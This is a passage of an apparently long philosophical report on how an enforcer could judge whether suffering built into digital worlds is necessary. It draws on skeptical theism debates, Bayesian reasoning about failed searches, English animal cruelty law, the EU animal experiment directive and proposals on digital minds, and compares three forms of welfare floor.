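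An enforcer doesn't face this difficulty, because it can know about the floor even if the inhabitants don't. Hasker's complaint about deception still applies. Saying nothing about the floor would be less serious than lying, but people would notice that fires and diseases never caused more than a certain amount of pain, and their scientists would ask why. To keep the secret, the creators would have to invent false explanations and perhaps falsify evidence, on a scale that Shea's conditions for an acceptable world rule out. The inhabitants also couldn't complain when their creators broke a floor they didn't know about.

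If the inhabitants do know about the floor, they should also know that it sometimes fails. Hasker's argument assumes a God who never misses anything, so that whatever harm occurs must be justified. Suppose an enforcer stops 99 per cent of needless serious assaults. The inhabitants attempt 10,000 serious assaults, and the enforcer allows ten because any way of stopping them would be worse than the assault itself. Of the other 9,990, about 100 succeed. A person whose assault succeeds should therefore conclude that it was needless with a probability of about 91 per cent. Even someone who accepts Hasker's second step can't excuse the attack by pointing out that nobody stopped it.

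Hardships that the enforcer has approved are more troublesome. Suppose the enforcer agrees that a mild epidemic is necessary because fighting it will teach people to cooperate. A doctor who hears this might decide that the patients are supposed to be ill and go home. But the enforcer approved the epidemic only because it expected people to fight it, and it never decided that any particular patient had to suffer. The inhabitants should be told this too. If they still give up after hearing it, the epidemic won't produce the cooperation that was supposed to justify it.

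Ordinary policing answers part of Hasker's worry. People who live in cities with police, ambulances and hospitals still mostly avoid stabbing each other, and many will help a stranger who collapses in the street. Protection from serious harm evidently doesn't make most people indifferent to it. But police forces often fail, and people don't infer from an unsolved murder that it was for the best, which is the inference Hasker thinks would damage morality. Experience with the police therefore gives some reassurance about protection that sometimes fails, but much less about protection that never does.

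Hasker (2012), in *Human Freedom and the Problem of Evil*, objects instead to routine protection from outside. He says God is not an "omnipresent policeman", because members of a real community are responsible for one another, and an outsider who routinely protected them would relieve them of that responsibility. His objection still allows occasional rescue.

The inhabitants' own police don't relieve them of responsibility in this way, since running a police force is one way people look after each other. A floor could therefore require creators to make worlds whose inhabitants can stop most serious harm themselves, and to intervene only when the inhabitants fail. A neighbour who hears a child screaming would still have good reason to break down the door, because the creators might not act in time. But if nobody came, the creators could not let the child go on suffering in order to improve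 the neighbours' characters.

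## How an enforcer could judge necessity

An enforcer that permits only necessary hardship has to be able to recognise it. Rowe faced a similar difficulty when he called the fawn's suffering pointless, since he couldn't examine every good there might be. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning, he applied it to the fawn and to a real case, the murder of a five-year-old girl in Michigan in 1986:

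- No good we know of would justify an all-powerful, all-knowing being in permitting these evils.
- So it is likely that no good at all would justify it.

For Rowe, we know of a good if we can conceive of it and recognise that it is good in itself. It need not have happened yet, so everlasting happiness in heaven counts. He rejects each known good as a justification for the suffering because an all-powerful being could bring it about without the suffering, because it isn't worth the suffering, or both.

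Philosophers call the step from "we see no reason" to "there is no reason" a "noseeum" inference, after a biting insect that is usually too small to see. Such inferences are sometimes good. Alston points out that if you search your desk carefully and don't find a letter, you can conclude that it isn't there. But if you don't know quantum mechanics, you can't conclude that a treatise on it is well done just because it looks that way to you.

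Many people may judge suffering pointless without first searching for a reason for it. McAllister, Church and colleagues, in *Empirical Challenges to the Evidential Problem of Evil*, think most people simply see the fawn's suffering as pointless. They discuss an experiment with 1,506 participants that varied whether the animal was a fawn, a boar or a vulture, partly to test whether cuteness drives the reaction. An enforcer has good reason to be wary of such reactions, because created minds may vary in how appealing they look, and some may not have a face.

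### When failing to see something is evidence

In 1984, Stephen Wykstra proposed a condition for noseeum inferences, in which you conclude that something isn't there because you don't see it. Put simply, the inference is justified only if it is reasonable to believe that you would probably see the thing if it were there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Skeptical Theism* illustrates this with a doctor who drops a needle, looks it over and announces that it is free of germs. The doctor's claim is unjustified because a contaminated needle would look the same.

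Wykstra argued that Rowe is in the doctor's position. A one-month-old baby can't understand why its parents allow a painful treatment, and the gap between God's mind and ours is at least as large. So even if God had excellent reasons for permitting the fawn's suffering, we should expect not to see them. This is the central idea of skeptical theism, the view that our failure to see a justifying reason for an evil is poor evidence that there is none. Perrine and Wykstra (2017), in *Skeptical Theism*, add that the view is supposed to defeat various arguments from evil, not only Rowe's.

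Critics objected that the condition rules out ordinary learning from experience. If a child has slept at nap time every day for three months, a parent can reasonably believe that the child is asleep today. Yet the parent would have the same three months of evidence if the child were awake. Wykstra and Perrine therefore restated the condition in terms of probability. In their version, evidence can move a person from doubt to belief only if the person can reasonably think that evidence would be less than 50% likely if the belief were false.

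Alston thought Rowe could exploit weaknesses in the comparison with parents, so he offered other comparisons. A new physics student who can't follow a theorist's argument shouldn't conclude that the theorist has no good reasons, and a beginner at chess shouldn't conclude that one of Garry Kasparov's moves is pointless. Someone who has never left a forest can't conclude that there is nothing beyond it. Alston says that even if we could rule out every reason anyone has proposed for God's permitting an evil, God may have "more tricks up His sleeve than we can envisage".

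Michael Bergmann put the doubt into three theses. The first is that we have no good reason to think the possible goods we know of are representative of all possible goods. The other two apply the same doubt to possible evils and to the connections between goods and the evils that God would have to permit to obtain them. A gardener who has grown only habaneros shouldn't draw conclusions about every kind of hot pepper, and Bergmann thinks Rowe's sample of goods is no better. Bergmann claims only that we have no good reason to trust our sample, not that it is misleading. Jonback observes that this wording suggests we should change our minds if someone gives us such a reason.

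Rowe replied that Kasparov has an opponent and therefore a motive for hiding his plans, but God does not. Understanding why we suffer would help us bear it, so a loving God would have a strong reason to explain. If the explanation were beyond us, he could at least comfort us, as a parent stays with a child through a painful operation. Skeptical theists answer that God's silence might serve some good we don't know about.

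### Whether this doubt would stop us helping anyone

Almeida and Oppy begin *Sceptical Theism and Evidential Arguments from Evil* by attacking an extreme version of the view, Wykstra's original claim that suffering shouldn't reduce our confidence in God at all. They imagine that we discover trillions of intelligent beings on other planets, all living in unrelieved misery, and can't think of any good it might serve. They find it absurd to say that this would be no evidence against God. Wykstra later withdrew his claim.

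Almeida and Oppy explain that a justifying reason might be one we could understand or one we couldn't. A failed search makes it less likely that there is a reason we could understand, so it should also make us less confident that there is any reason. Suppose we start with a 40 per cent chance that there is no reason, a 40 per cent chance that there is one we could understand and a 20 per cent chance that there is one we couldn't. If a thorough search rules out the reasons we could understand, the chance that there is no reason rises to 40 out of 60, or about 67 per cent.

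Their main objection is about what we ought to do. If you see someone attacking a child and could easily stop it, you have a powerful reason to intervene. You can think of no good reason not to, so you conclude that you should. That conclusion rests on a noseeum inference, which moves from seeing no good reason to there probably being none. If our ignorance of possible goods prevents us from saying that God probably has no reason to permit the attack, it should also prevent us from saying that you probably have no reason to permit it. You would then have no grounds for intervening.

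Bergmann and Michael Rea replied that believers know God has commanded them to prevent such things. In *Reply to Bergmann and Rea*, Almeida and Oppy answer that a God with unknown reasons for permitting murder might also have unknown reasons for issuing commands that we ought not to follow. Bergmann and Rea also argued, without mentioning God, that you should stop the attack whether or not some hidden reason to allow it exists. You have a strong reason to stop it, you have found no reason to allow it, and nothing suggests that you could find one in time.

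Almeida and Oppy deny that this follows unless you also think a hidden reason is improbable. They give the example of someone who wants to cross a room but refuses to estimate how likely the floorboards are to be rotten. That person can't use practical reason to decide whether to cross, and they think you can't use it to decide whether to save the child if you refuse to assign any probability to a hidden benefit.

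The best reply comes from Daniel Howard-Snyder, who points out that the trouble, if there is any, comes from our theory of duty. If our duty depends on all the consequences of an action, we are often in doubt about it anyway, since nobody can foresee them all. If it depends on facts we can know, a good beyond our understanding doesn't cancel it. One could add that unknown consequences may favour saving the child as easily as they may count against it. Someone who treats them as roughly balanced has good reason to act on the harm they can see. This reasoning wouldn't apply to God, who would know the actual consequences. The assumption that the unknowns are balanced also goes further than Bergmann's theses, which don't imply it.

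### Creators who plead mystery

These philosophers were arguing about God, and none of them proposes applying their arguments to digital creators. That application is this report's own analysis, as are the rules and numbers below.

The creators of a harsh digital world might tell an enforcer that its plagues serve a purpose too deep for outsiders to grasp. This is the skeptical theist's defence, and it puts the enforcer in the baby's place. But the enforcer has to decide whether to stop a plague, so its position is closer to that of the person watching the attack. The defence then fails whether Howard-Snyder or Almeida and Oppy are right. If Howard-Snyder is right that our duty can depend on what we are able to know, an enforcer that sees a plague and no reason for it should stop it, even though a reason may exist. If Almeida and Oppy are right, the defence would excuse anyone who stood by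 during any crime.

Alston allows that a person might have sufficient grounds, such as religious experience, for believing in a perfectly good God. That person could then infer that God has a reason for the fawn's suffering without knowing what it is. Nobody can make the same inference about the creators of a digital world, because nobody has grounds for thinking that a community of programmers is perfectly good.

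Alston ended his paper with a list of six limits on human judgement, and most of them matter less when the creator is finite.

| Limit on our judgement of God | What changes with digital creators |
|---|---|
| We lack data, such as people's secret thoughts and the distant future | The enforcer can ask for records of every inhabitant, though not for records of the future |
| Whole worlds are too complex to compare | The enforcer can compare two worlds that differ in one feature |
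| We don't know which systems of natural law are possible | The enforcer needs to know only which ones these creators could build |
| We don't know every possible reason | The creators can state the reason they acted on |
| There may be kinds of value we don't know | The creators can describe what they value, though outsiders may not appreciate it |
| We are bad at judging large, complex wholes | The difficulty remains, though a superintelligent enforcer might be better at it |

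Alston doubts that anyone knows whether God could remove the underground tensions that cause earthquakes and still have mountains, streams and fertile soil. Digital creators could simulate an uninhabited planet without those tensions and see whether crops would grow.

Digital creators can usually explain their reasons, so Rowe's complaint about silence is stronger against them than against God. If they fear that explaining would give their ideas to rivals, the enforcer can promise confidentiality.

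The plea might still succeed in some cases. The creators may be far more intelligent than the enforcer, especially if the enforcer is a committee of humans. Amateurs can't follow all of Kasparov's moves, but other grandmasters can follow many of them, and he has a long record of winning. Similarly, the creators could explain themselves to a third party who can understand them, or show that their earlier predictions came true. They may also care about something that only minds with unfamiliar senses can appreciate, and then the enforcer might have to consult such minds.

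The plea is most convincing when the creators don't understand the reason either. Doctors have used effective drugs before anyone knew how they worked. Creators might likewise find that worlds with hard winters reliably produce closer friendships, without knowing why. The enforcer could then check their results in place of an explanation, but if they had neither, it would have to take their word.

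### The same inference in reverse

An enforcer that approves a hardship makes a noseeum inference of its own. It looks for a gentler route to the same good, finds none and concludes that none exists. Alston's warning about claims that something doesn't exist applies too, because the enforcer may not have thought of every design. The creators therefore can't rely too heavily on the enforcer's ignorance to defend a hardship. If the enforcer knows too little about digital worlds to see the creators' reasons, it probably also knows too little to notice a better design.

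Failing to find a gentler route is stronger evidence that a hardship is needed when the enforcer misses fewer of the routes that exist. Suppose an enforcer examines 1,000 proposed hardships, of which 500 are needed, and never mistakes an unworkable route for a workable one. It then finds no gentler route in any of the 500 cases where the hardship is needed. If it misses the gentler route in 10 per cent of the other cases, it also finds nothing in 50 of those, so the hardship is needed in 500 of the 550 failed searches, or 91 per cent. If it misses the route in 90 per cent of them, it finds nothing in 450, and the hardship is needed in 500 of the 950 failed searches, or 53 per cent.

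In general, if p is the probability that the hardship is needed before the search and m is the chance of missing a route that exists, the probability after a failed search is

p ÷ (p + (1 − p) × m).

A failed search for a route always raises the probability that none exists, at least a little, unless the enforcer was certain to miss any route or was already certain of the answer. Almeida and Oppy also use Bayes' theorem to show that failing to find God's reasons is at least weak evidence that he has none. Wykstra and Perrine's version of the condition sets a limit of one half, so of the two searches above, the one that misses 10 per cent meets the condition and the one that misses 90 per cent does not.

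The enforcer's starting odds also matter. Rowe began with even odds that God exists, in order to set aside all other evidence, and critics have questioned that choice. Even odds that a digital hardship is necessary may be too generous to the creators, because a single gentler design would make the hardship needless and there may be thousands of possible designs.

| Probability that the hardship is needed, before the search | After a failed search that misses 10% of routes | That misses 50% | That misses 90% |
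|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 71% | 33% | 22% |
| 50% | 91% | 67% | 53% |
| 80% | 98% | 89% | 82% |

An enforcer could estimate how often its investigators miss a gentler route by giving them 50 old designs for which someone has already found one, without telling them so. If they find 45 of the routes, they have missed 10 per cent. The true rate is probably higher, because the test uses only routes that somebody has thought of.

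Several searches are better than one if they are independent. Three searches that each miss half the routes would together miss one in eight. If an enforcer starts with even odds that the hardship is necessary, and all three searches find no alternative, the probability that it is necessary rises to 89 per cent. But investigators with the same training tend to overlook the same things, so a third such team may add very little.

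Even a good search for needless hardship will miss some in a large world. Oliveira (2019), in *Skeptical Theism and the Paradox of Evil*, starts from the preface paradox, in which an author has good grounds for every statement in a book but also for thinking that the book contains a mistake. Oliveira argues that apparently pointless evils, taken together, can likewise count against God even if skeptical theism is true. Suppose a digital world has 20 hardships, and the enforcer is 91 per cent confident that each is needed. If the cases are independent, the chance that all 20 are needed is about 15 per cent.

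The hardships may not be independent. Some skeptical theists object to adding up evils one by one, because a single explanation might cover them all. If all 20 hardships come from one law of nature that the world can't do without, they may all be necessary. Otherwise the enforcer should expect about two to be needless, and should keep looking even after approving every one.

### What the creators say

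The easiest evidence to obtain is the creators' own account of what good a hardship is meant to achieve. Nobody can look for a gentler way to achieve that good until the creators have named it.

Creators who want to keep a hardship have a motive to call it necessary. If all creators whose hardship is necessary say so, and 95 per cent of those whose hardship is unnecessary say the same, an enforcer who initially thought a hardship 50 per cent likely to be necessary should raise that estimate only to about 51 per cent after hearing the claim. Creators can also define their purpose so that only the hardship achieves it, as the creators who wanted a triumph over real agony did.

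A community that claims to have unknowable reasons for its plagues gives an enforcer even less reason to trust its word. Law (2014), in *Sceptical theism and a lying God*, defends Erik Wielenberg's argument that skeptical theism undermines trust in God's word. If God may have reasons beyond our understanding for permitting horrors, he may also have such reasons for deceiving us, so we can't rely on his promise of heaven when his word is our only evidence for it. The community might likewise have unknowable reasons for lying to the enforcer.

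The enforcer can judge necessity more easily if the creators state the purpose of a hardship before the world starts, in terms that others can check. For example, they might state that a shortage is meant to double the number of people who share food with strangers, and that they will end it if nothing has changed after 30 days. If they never count who shares, or make most of their money from spectators, the enforcer has good reason to doubt the stated purpose.

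### Running a gentler world

An enforcer could test the claim of necessity directly by comparing worlds that are alike except that some have less hardship. If people in the milder worlds become just as generous, the extra hardship was needless. Running several worlds of each kind helps to rule out luck, since one unusually selfish leader could make people in a single mild world less generous.

But the trials contain created minds, who may suffer so that others won't have to. Their creators can reduce this suffering by starting with the gentlest design and adding hardship only if the good fails to appear. For example, if rationing is enough, they never have to run the famine.

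Suppose a community plans a world of a million people, and each would suffer 8 units from a famine or 3 from rationing, as in the earlier example. Testing rationing on 1,000 people would cause 3,000 units of suffering. If it worked, the community could spare a million people 5 units each, or 5 million in all. Even if rationing had only a 1 per cent chance of working, the trial would prevent 50,000 units on average.

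That is a strong argument for running the trial, but it doesn't make the 1,000 people disposable. They have the same claims on their creators as anyone else, so the creators can't delete them when the trial ends, and must account for the resources needed to give them decent lives afterwards. The trial should also pass the necessity test itself, so nobody should go hungry in it if the creators could answer the question with an uninhabited model.

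A trial also tests only the designs someone thought to include. If rationing fails, a world where people form bonds by making music together might still work. Small trials can mislead too, since a thousand people who all know one another may share food for reasons that wouldn't apply among a million strangers.

### Looking inside the minds

An enforcer might be able to examine the inhabitants' internal states as well as what they say and do. This could reveal suffering that they hide and show which part of a hardship produces its benefit. If the rescuers in a flooded town learn from planning and practice, and their terror only makes them forget what they learned, the creators have no reason to keep the terror.

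The inhabitants' own reports may be worthless, because creators can build minds that always say they are content, whether or not they suffer. Their behaviour may not reveal suffering either, if the creators have also removed the urge to escape.

The enforcer would have to know which internal processes amount to suffering, and scientists don't agree on a theory for identifying them. In the meantime, it could look for signs that the creators had trained the inhabitants' reports separately from the rest of their minds. It could also require creators to keep a copy of each mind's design from before any training to give cheerful answers. If a community refused, it would be concealing the evidence most likely to count against it.

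Even a perfect measurement of suffering wouldn't show whether a gentler route exists.

### Waiting to see what happens

Once a world is running, the enforcer can check whether a hardship produces the good that was supposed to justify it. A famine that has produced only theft and despair after a year is hard to defend, though good results alone wouldn't show that the famine was necessary.

The drawback is that the harm has already happened by the time anyone measures it. This problem can be much worse in digital worlds because they can run faster than the world outside. If a world runs 1,000 times as fast as the enforcer's clock, a monthly review comes once every 83 years for the inhabitants, and people could be born, starve and die between reviews. The enforcer should therefore set review dates by the inhabitants' time, and might forbid high speeds until the community has shown that the hardship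 serves its purpose.

A review can also come too early. Character may take years to develop, so almost any hardship would fail a review after one week. Creators can exploit this by asking for a little more time whenever the results are bad. An end date agreed before the world starts would prevent that, and permission should lapse on that date unless the creators can show some benefit.

### Who should have to prove it

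The enforcer will never be certain, so it needs a rule for doubtful cases. It can err by either allowing a needless hardship or forbidding a necessary one. The world with the earlier famine has a total value of +4. We can suppose that a world with rationing would have a value of +9 if rationing worked. Building nothing has a value of 0.

| | The famine is needed | Rationing would work |
|---|---|---|
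| The enforcer allows the famine | +4 | +4 |
| The enforcer forbids it | 0 | +9 |

Wrongly allowing the famine loses 5 units, and wrongly forbidding it loses 4. If the enforcer cares only about the expected total, it should allow the famine when the probability that it is needed is above 5/9, or about 56 per cent. The careful search gave 91 per cent, which is enough to justify allowing the famine, while the poor search gave 53 per cent, which is slightly too low.

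This assumes that a community forbidden to have a famine will go on to discover rationing. If it would give up half the time, forbidding the famine after the poor search is worth only about 2.1 on average, and allowing it looks better. The result also depends on how heavily we count suffering. Doubling its weight lowers the famine world's value from +4 to −4, and the enforcer should then refuse it even if the famine is necessary.

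There are good reasons to put the burden of proof on the creators of a new world, as licensing laws do for many risky activities. The creators know their design best, and they are the ones who want to go ahead. If the burden were on the enforcer, the creators could win by withholding information. Also, if the enforcer wrongly allows a famine, the inhabitants starve, whereas if it wrongly forbids one, the people who would have lived there never exist, so none of them is deprived of anything. Someone who thinks it is important to create happy people will count that as a real loss, but a famine can't be undone, while the creators can usually apply again with better evidence.

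An enforcer could require the creators to name the good they want, show that a competent search with a known miss rate found no gentler way to reach it, and answer any specific alternative that someone proposes. It would be unreasonable to require proof that no gentler way exists, because nobody could provide it. A critic who says only that there might be a better design hasn't given the creators anything to answer. That possibility already counts against them through the miss rate, and if the possibility alone were enough to block a world, no community could include any hardship.

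The standard of proof should rise with the severity of the suffering. Creators shouldn't need a research programme to justify minor hardships such as lost elections or tired legs. For months of agony, even 91 per cent confidence that the suffering is necessary may be too low, since an enforcer that approved 100 such cases at that level would expect about nine to be needless.

The enforcer should be more cautious about a world that is already running, where people may have built their lives around a hardship. Suppose it suspects that the yearly drought in a centuries-old desert world is needless. If it floods the desert and is wrong, it may destroy a way of life that nobody can rebuild. It could first require the creators to ensure that nobody dies of thirst, which takes little evidence to justify, and leave the drought alone until it has much better evidence.

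## Existing necessity tests and the form a welfare floor could take

English courts were already deciding in the nineteenth century whether animal suffering was necessary. The best-known case is *Ford v. Wiley*, decided by the Queen's Bench Division in 1889. Wiley, a Norfolk farmer, had his men saw the horns off thirty-two oxen, close to the skull. They fixed each animal's head between two posts, and two men held it still while a third cut with an ordinary saw. One of the men said you might have heard the oxen a mile off, and that he would never do it again. Some of the wounds were still discharging pus twenty-five days later.

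Wiley's side argued that hornless cattle couldn't gore one another, fattened faster, took up less room and sold for up to £2 more. The local magistrates acquitted him of cruelty, but two senior judges, Lord Coleridge and Mr Justice Hawkins, held that they should have convicted. In the judges' view, causing an animal substantial pain is lawful only if it meets two conditions:

- A legitimate purpose requires the pain, and no less painful method would reasonably achieve it.
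- The purpose is important enough to justify that much pain. Otherwise the owner has to give the purpose up, even if nothing else would achieve it.

Rowe's definition of gratuitous suffering contains similar conditions.

The judges thought Wiley failed on both counts. Farmers in nearly all of England and Wales had stopped sawing off horns twenty years earlier, and had since raised millions of cattle without trouble. Vets testified that cutting two inches off the tips stopped the animals from butting. Farmers who wanted hornless cattle could also buy a naturally hornless breed for slightly more money. As for proportion, Coleridge thought a few pounds of profit could not justify such torment. Hawkins pointed out that sewing up sheep's eyelids might fatten them faster, but no legislature would allow it.

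An enforcer could use the same kind of evidence. If fifty digital worlds have generous inhabitants and only one of them has famines, its creators will find it hard to argue that people need famines to become generous.

Hawkins also considered farmers who honestly believe they are doing nothing wrong. A reasonable mistake about the facts might be a defence, but a mistaken belief that the law permits the operation is not. In *Barnard v. Evans* (1925), the Divisional Court held that prosecutors don't have to prove that a defendant knew the suffering was unnecessary. By these standards, creators who sincerely believed that famine builds character would still need reasonable grounds for believing it.

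### Unnecessary suffering in modern British law

Under section 4 of the UK's *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, a person commits an offence if they cause a protected animal unnecessary suffering, by acting or failing to act, and knew or should have known that it would suffer. Anyone responsible for an animal also commits an offence if they fail to take reasonable steps to stop someone else from making it suffer unnecessarily. Similar rules for digital worlds would cover both suffering that creators build in and suffering they knowingly leave in.

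The Act lists considerations that help a court to decide whether suffering was unnecessary:

- whether the person could reasonably have avoided or reduced it
- whether they were complying with a relevant law, licence or code of practice
- whether they had a legitimate purpose, such as benefiting the animal or protecting a person, property or another animal
- whether the suffering was proportionate to that purpose
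- whether they acted as a reasonably competent and humane person would.

The Act gives no formula for combining these considerations, so much of the practical detail is in the codes. *One Billion Crimes* (2023) notes that the rules specific to pigs take up six pages and the code of practice for pigs fifty-four. Breaking a code isn't an offence in itself, but it can be evidence that suffering was unnecessary. A welfare floor could combine a short rule with a long code that experts could revise as they found better ways to design a world. The communities shouldn't write the code alone, though, or each could list its own habits as good practice.

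A floor modelled on section 4 would also have a serious gap, because the section doesn't apply to destroying an animal in an appropriate and humane way. An equivalent rule would let creators painlessly delete an inhabitant whenever they liked. If created minds have a claim to go on living, the floor has to protect that claim separately.

### Experiments on animals

According to the official notes to the *Animal Welfare Act 2006*, the older Act that section 4 was meant to update made an exception for suffering caused under the law on animal experiments. Such experiments usually have their own rules, because the animals suffer for somebody else's benefit. The European Union's *Directive 2010/63/EU* (2010) covers experiments that may hurt live vertebrates, or cephalopods such as octopuses, at least as much as the prick of a needle. Researchers need permission in advance, which can be given only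 for purposes on a fixed list. The list includes basic research, medicine, conservation and higher education, but not entertainment.

Researchers may not use live animals if EU law recognises another way to get the result. Otherwise, they should prefer methods that use the fewest animals, use the animals least able to suffer, and cause the least pain. These duties apply the 3Rs (replacement, reduction and refinement), which Bostrom suggested adapting for digital minds. The authority then has to weigh the remaining harm against the expected benefit, so it can reject an experiment even if there is no gentler way to do it.

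The authority also puts each procedure into one of four severity classes.

| Class | What the animal is likely to experience | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Non-recovery | General anaesthesia from which it never wakes | An operation that ends in the animal's death |
| Mild | Brief mild pain or distress | Taking a small sample from the ear |
| Moderate | Brief moderate pain, or long-lasting mild pain | Surgery with an anaesthetic, and painkillers afterwards |
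| Severe | Severe pain, or long-lasting moderate pain | Electric shocks the animal can't escape |

The class depends on the worst effects an individual animal is likely to experience after researchers have done what they can to reduce them. A large benefit to humans can't lower the class.

Finally, the Directive bans procedures that involve severe pain or distress that is likely to last and cannot be relieved. A national government may provisionally allow such a procedure for exceptional scientific reasons, but it must immediately send its justification and evidence to the European Commission and the other member states. The Commission has thirty days to put the matter before a committee, and then either authorises the exception for a limited time or requires the government to withdraw it.

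Two less prominent animal research rules would be useful in digital worlds. Researchers may not give an animal a drug that stops it from showing pain unless they also give it enough pain relief. An equivalent rule would forbid creators from training a suffering mind to look cheerful. The second rule is that if an authority withdraws permission for a project, the animals' welfare must not suffer as a result. An enforcer that closed a cruel digital world would likewise have to ensure that someone looked after the inhabitants.

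### How the weighing works in practice

Authorities seldom refuse permission for animal experiments. Azilagbetor, Shaw and Elger (2024), in *Animal Research Regulation*, cite figures in which the UK, France, Germany, Spain, Poland and Denmark had rejected no applications. This doesn't prove that the authorities are careless, since researchers can design their experiments to meet the rules and committees often ask for changes before approving a project. Committees that review research on humans also approve nearly everything, but human volunteers can still refuse to take part.

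The applications themselves give more reason for concern. *Approved Ambiguities* (Jörgensen, Weber and colleagues, 2025) examined a random sample of 44 Swedish applications from 2020, all approved for the maximum of five years. Almost a third didn't mention harm to the animals in the main part of the form. Only one indicated how likely the promised benefits were, and it claimed only "great potential". Only five clearly described, for every procedure, the signs of suffering at which researchers would step in. One public summary claimed that the animals would experience no negative effects, although the committee had classed the project as severe.

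Some of these gaps arose because the form didn't ask for everything the law required. But a committee can't properly weigh a harm that nobody has described against a benefit of unknown probability. An EU expert group had already advised reviewers not to assume that claims of benefit were correct and to be ready to reject poor projects, according to *Reviewing the Review*, an earlier study of the Swedish system.

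Eggel and Grimm (2018), in *Necessary, but Not Sufficient*, argue that nobody can assess the practical benefits of research in advance. If researchers knew that an experiment would lead to a cancer treatment, they would have little need to run it.

Pound and Nicol (2018), in *Retrospective harm benefit analysis of pre-clinical animal research for six treatment interventions*, instead looked back at 212 studies that used about 27,000 animals to test treatments for conditions such as stroke and osteoporosis. A panel of animal-welfare experts rated the harms, most often as severe. Pound and Nicol compared these harms with the benefits to patients, taking account of the quality and influence of the research, and judged fewer than 7 per cent of the studies permissible.

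That figure can't be used to judge the Directive, since the studies date from 1967 to 2005 and most took place in the United States. A study that achieved nothing may also have been a reasonable gamble. If each of 100 studies has a 7 per cent chance of saving thousands of lives, it may be right to approve them all, even though about 93 will achieve nothing. But Pound and Nicol also report that all the studies were of poor quality, which bad luck doesn't explain.

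Creators who want to run a harsh digital world will also be tempted to describe the benefits fully and the harms vaguely. An enforcer could refuse to consider an application until the creators state how many inhabitants will suffer, how badly and for how long, and how likely the promised good is.

### Whether these tests forbid only waste

The American legal scholar Gary Francione made the best-known criticism of such laws in his 1995 book *Animals, Property, and the Law*. Francione argues that courts take an owner's use of an animal for granted and ask only whether the suffering was necessary for that use. People don't need to eat beef to be healthy, for example, but a court will treat a painful operation as necessary if farmers need it to produce beef. On this view, the law mainly forbids suffering that serves no accepted use, such as leaving a herd to starve, which usually wastes the owner's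 property as well. Francione thinks this is almost inevitable while animals are property, because courts weigh an owner's rights against the interests of the owner's property.

*Ford v. Wiley* gives Francione some support. Coleridge accepted as necessary whatever makes an animal fit for "its ordinary use", and neither judge asked whether people should raise cattle for meat. An Irish judge, whom Hawkins quotes and disagrees with, had gone much further in 1885. He thought sawing off horns was not unnecessary if it helped farmers prepare cattle for slaughter more quickly or cheaply. The EU Directive also exempts ordinary farming.

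Defenders of the law can point to the requirement of proportion. Wiley wanted to make more money from his cattle, an ordinary aim for a farmer, but the judges required him to accept less. Legislatures have sometimes rejected a purpose altogether. As Azilagbetor and colleagues note, the EU bans testing cosmetics on animals, however little the tests hurt. The political theorist Robert Garner has replied to Francione that property status can't determine how well the law protects animals, because they are property in both Britain and the United States, yet British law protects them better. The test can also become stricter as attitudes change. Coleridge expected his principle to reach practices that nobody had yet challenged in court.

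These replies show that the law can do more than prevent waste. But judges find it much easier to reject an unusual purpose than one that most people around them share. This would be a serious weakness in a welfare floor for digital worlds, because a community can make any purpose ordinary. If everyone in a community enjoys gladiator fights, making created minds fight to the death is ordinary there. The enforcer therefore shouldn't count a purpose as legitimate just because it is customary in the community that wants the hardship.

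### Proposals for digital minds

Created minds might also be property, since they run on computers that somebody else owns. Anders Sandberg discussed this in a 2014 paper, *Ethics of Brain Emulations*. A brain emulation is a program that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to work the same way, and its owner could delete, alter or secretly copy it. In a passage quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), Sandberg suggests that emulated people should have strict privacy, and that they should own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body.

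Sandberg proposes assuming that an emulated animal can feel whatever the original could, and treating it accordingly. An emulated mouse would then have at least the protection of a laboratory mouse, even without proof that it was conscious. Bostrom supports similar caution with a story about two pest exterminators who hear what may be knocking from inside a building they have sealed. One of them argues for fumigating anyway, because the sound might be only the wind.

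Sandberg's assumption is of little use for a mind designed from scratch, because there is no original to compare it with. It might also fail for a faulty emulation, which could suffer in ways the original never did.

Sandberg would apply the 3Rs to emulations. Researchers could replace a whole emulated brain with a simpler model that probably feels nothing, run fewer copies, and refine their experiments with virtual pain relief. A drug that relieves a real mouse's pain may also affect its breathing or immune system. In an emulation, researchers might be able to block the pain signals without changing anything else. Blocking pain could still spoil some results. In a study of how an epidemic spreads, for example, villagers who felt no pain might walk about and infect more people than they otherwise would.

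In 2025, Butlin and Lappas proposed stricter principles for organisations whose AI systems might be conscious. An organisation should deliberately build such a system only if doing so will contribute significantly to understanding AI consciousness and preventing mistreatment, and only with effective safeguards against suffering. It should proceed gradually, consult outside experts, and generally stop work on a system if it has made that system conscious by accident. It may accept more harm when it expects a greater benefit, but Butlin and Lappas think that deploying probably conscious systems on a large scale is very unlikely to be justified. They also want organisations to withhold technical details that would help irresponsible people build conscious systems and mistreat them.

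These principles would currently rule out even a pleasant digital world if we learned nothing from it about protecting its inhabitants. Butlin and Lappas intend them for a period when nobody knows how to build conscious systems safely, and expect that we will need different ones later. They reject the philosopher Thomas Metzinger's call for a worldwide moratorium on the research, partly because companies might create conscious systems by accident anyway.

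### Three possible floors

Once people can build digital worlds with confidence, a welfare floor could take at least three forms. A pure necessity test would permit any suffering, however severe, if a qualifying good could not be achieved with less. A fixed cap would forbid suffering above a certain level, whatever it was for, and permit everything below it. A combined floor would keep the cap and apply the necessity test to suffering below it.

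Suppose suffering runs from 0 to 10 and the cap is 6. The exact number is somewhat arbitrary, but that is true of any such limit. Three communities want permission for their worlds:

- The first wants a famine, which would cause suffering of 8, to teach people solidarity. Rationing would cause suffering of only 3 and might teach them as much.
- The second wants to give 10,000 villagers a disease that causes suffering of 9. The results would save 100,000 lives outside the digital world, and no model without conscious villagers would produce them.
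- The third runs a pleasant world where a billion people hear a faint buzzing all day. It causes suffering of 1 and serves no purpose, but nobody has bothered to remove it.

| World | Pure necessity test | Fixed cap | Combined floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Famine for solidarity | Depends on how well rationing works | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Disease research | Permitted | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Constant buzzing | Forbidden | Permitted | Forbidden |

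Under the pure necessity test, the enforcer can't decide about the famine until it has estimated how much solidarity would come from rationing instead. If rationing would produce much less than the famine, the enforcer might have to let people starve. The enforcer would also depend heavily on evidence from a community that wants the famine. With a cap on suffering, it needs to know only how badly people would suffer, though that isn't easy to measure either.

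A cap alone is easy to exploit, though. The community could reduce the famine until the suffering was 5.9 and then run it for any reason, including amusement. Under the combined floor, the community would still have to show that rationing wouldn't be enough.

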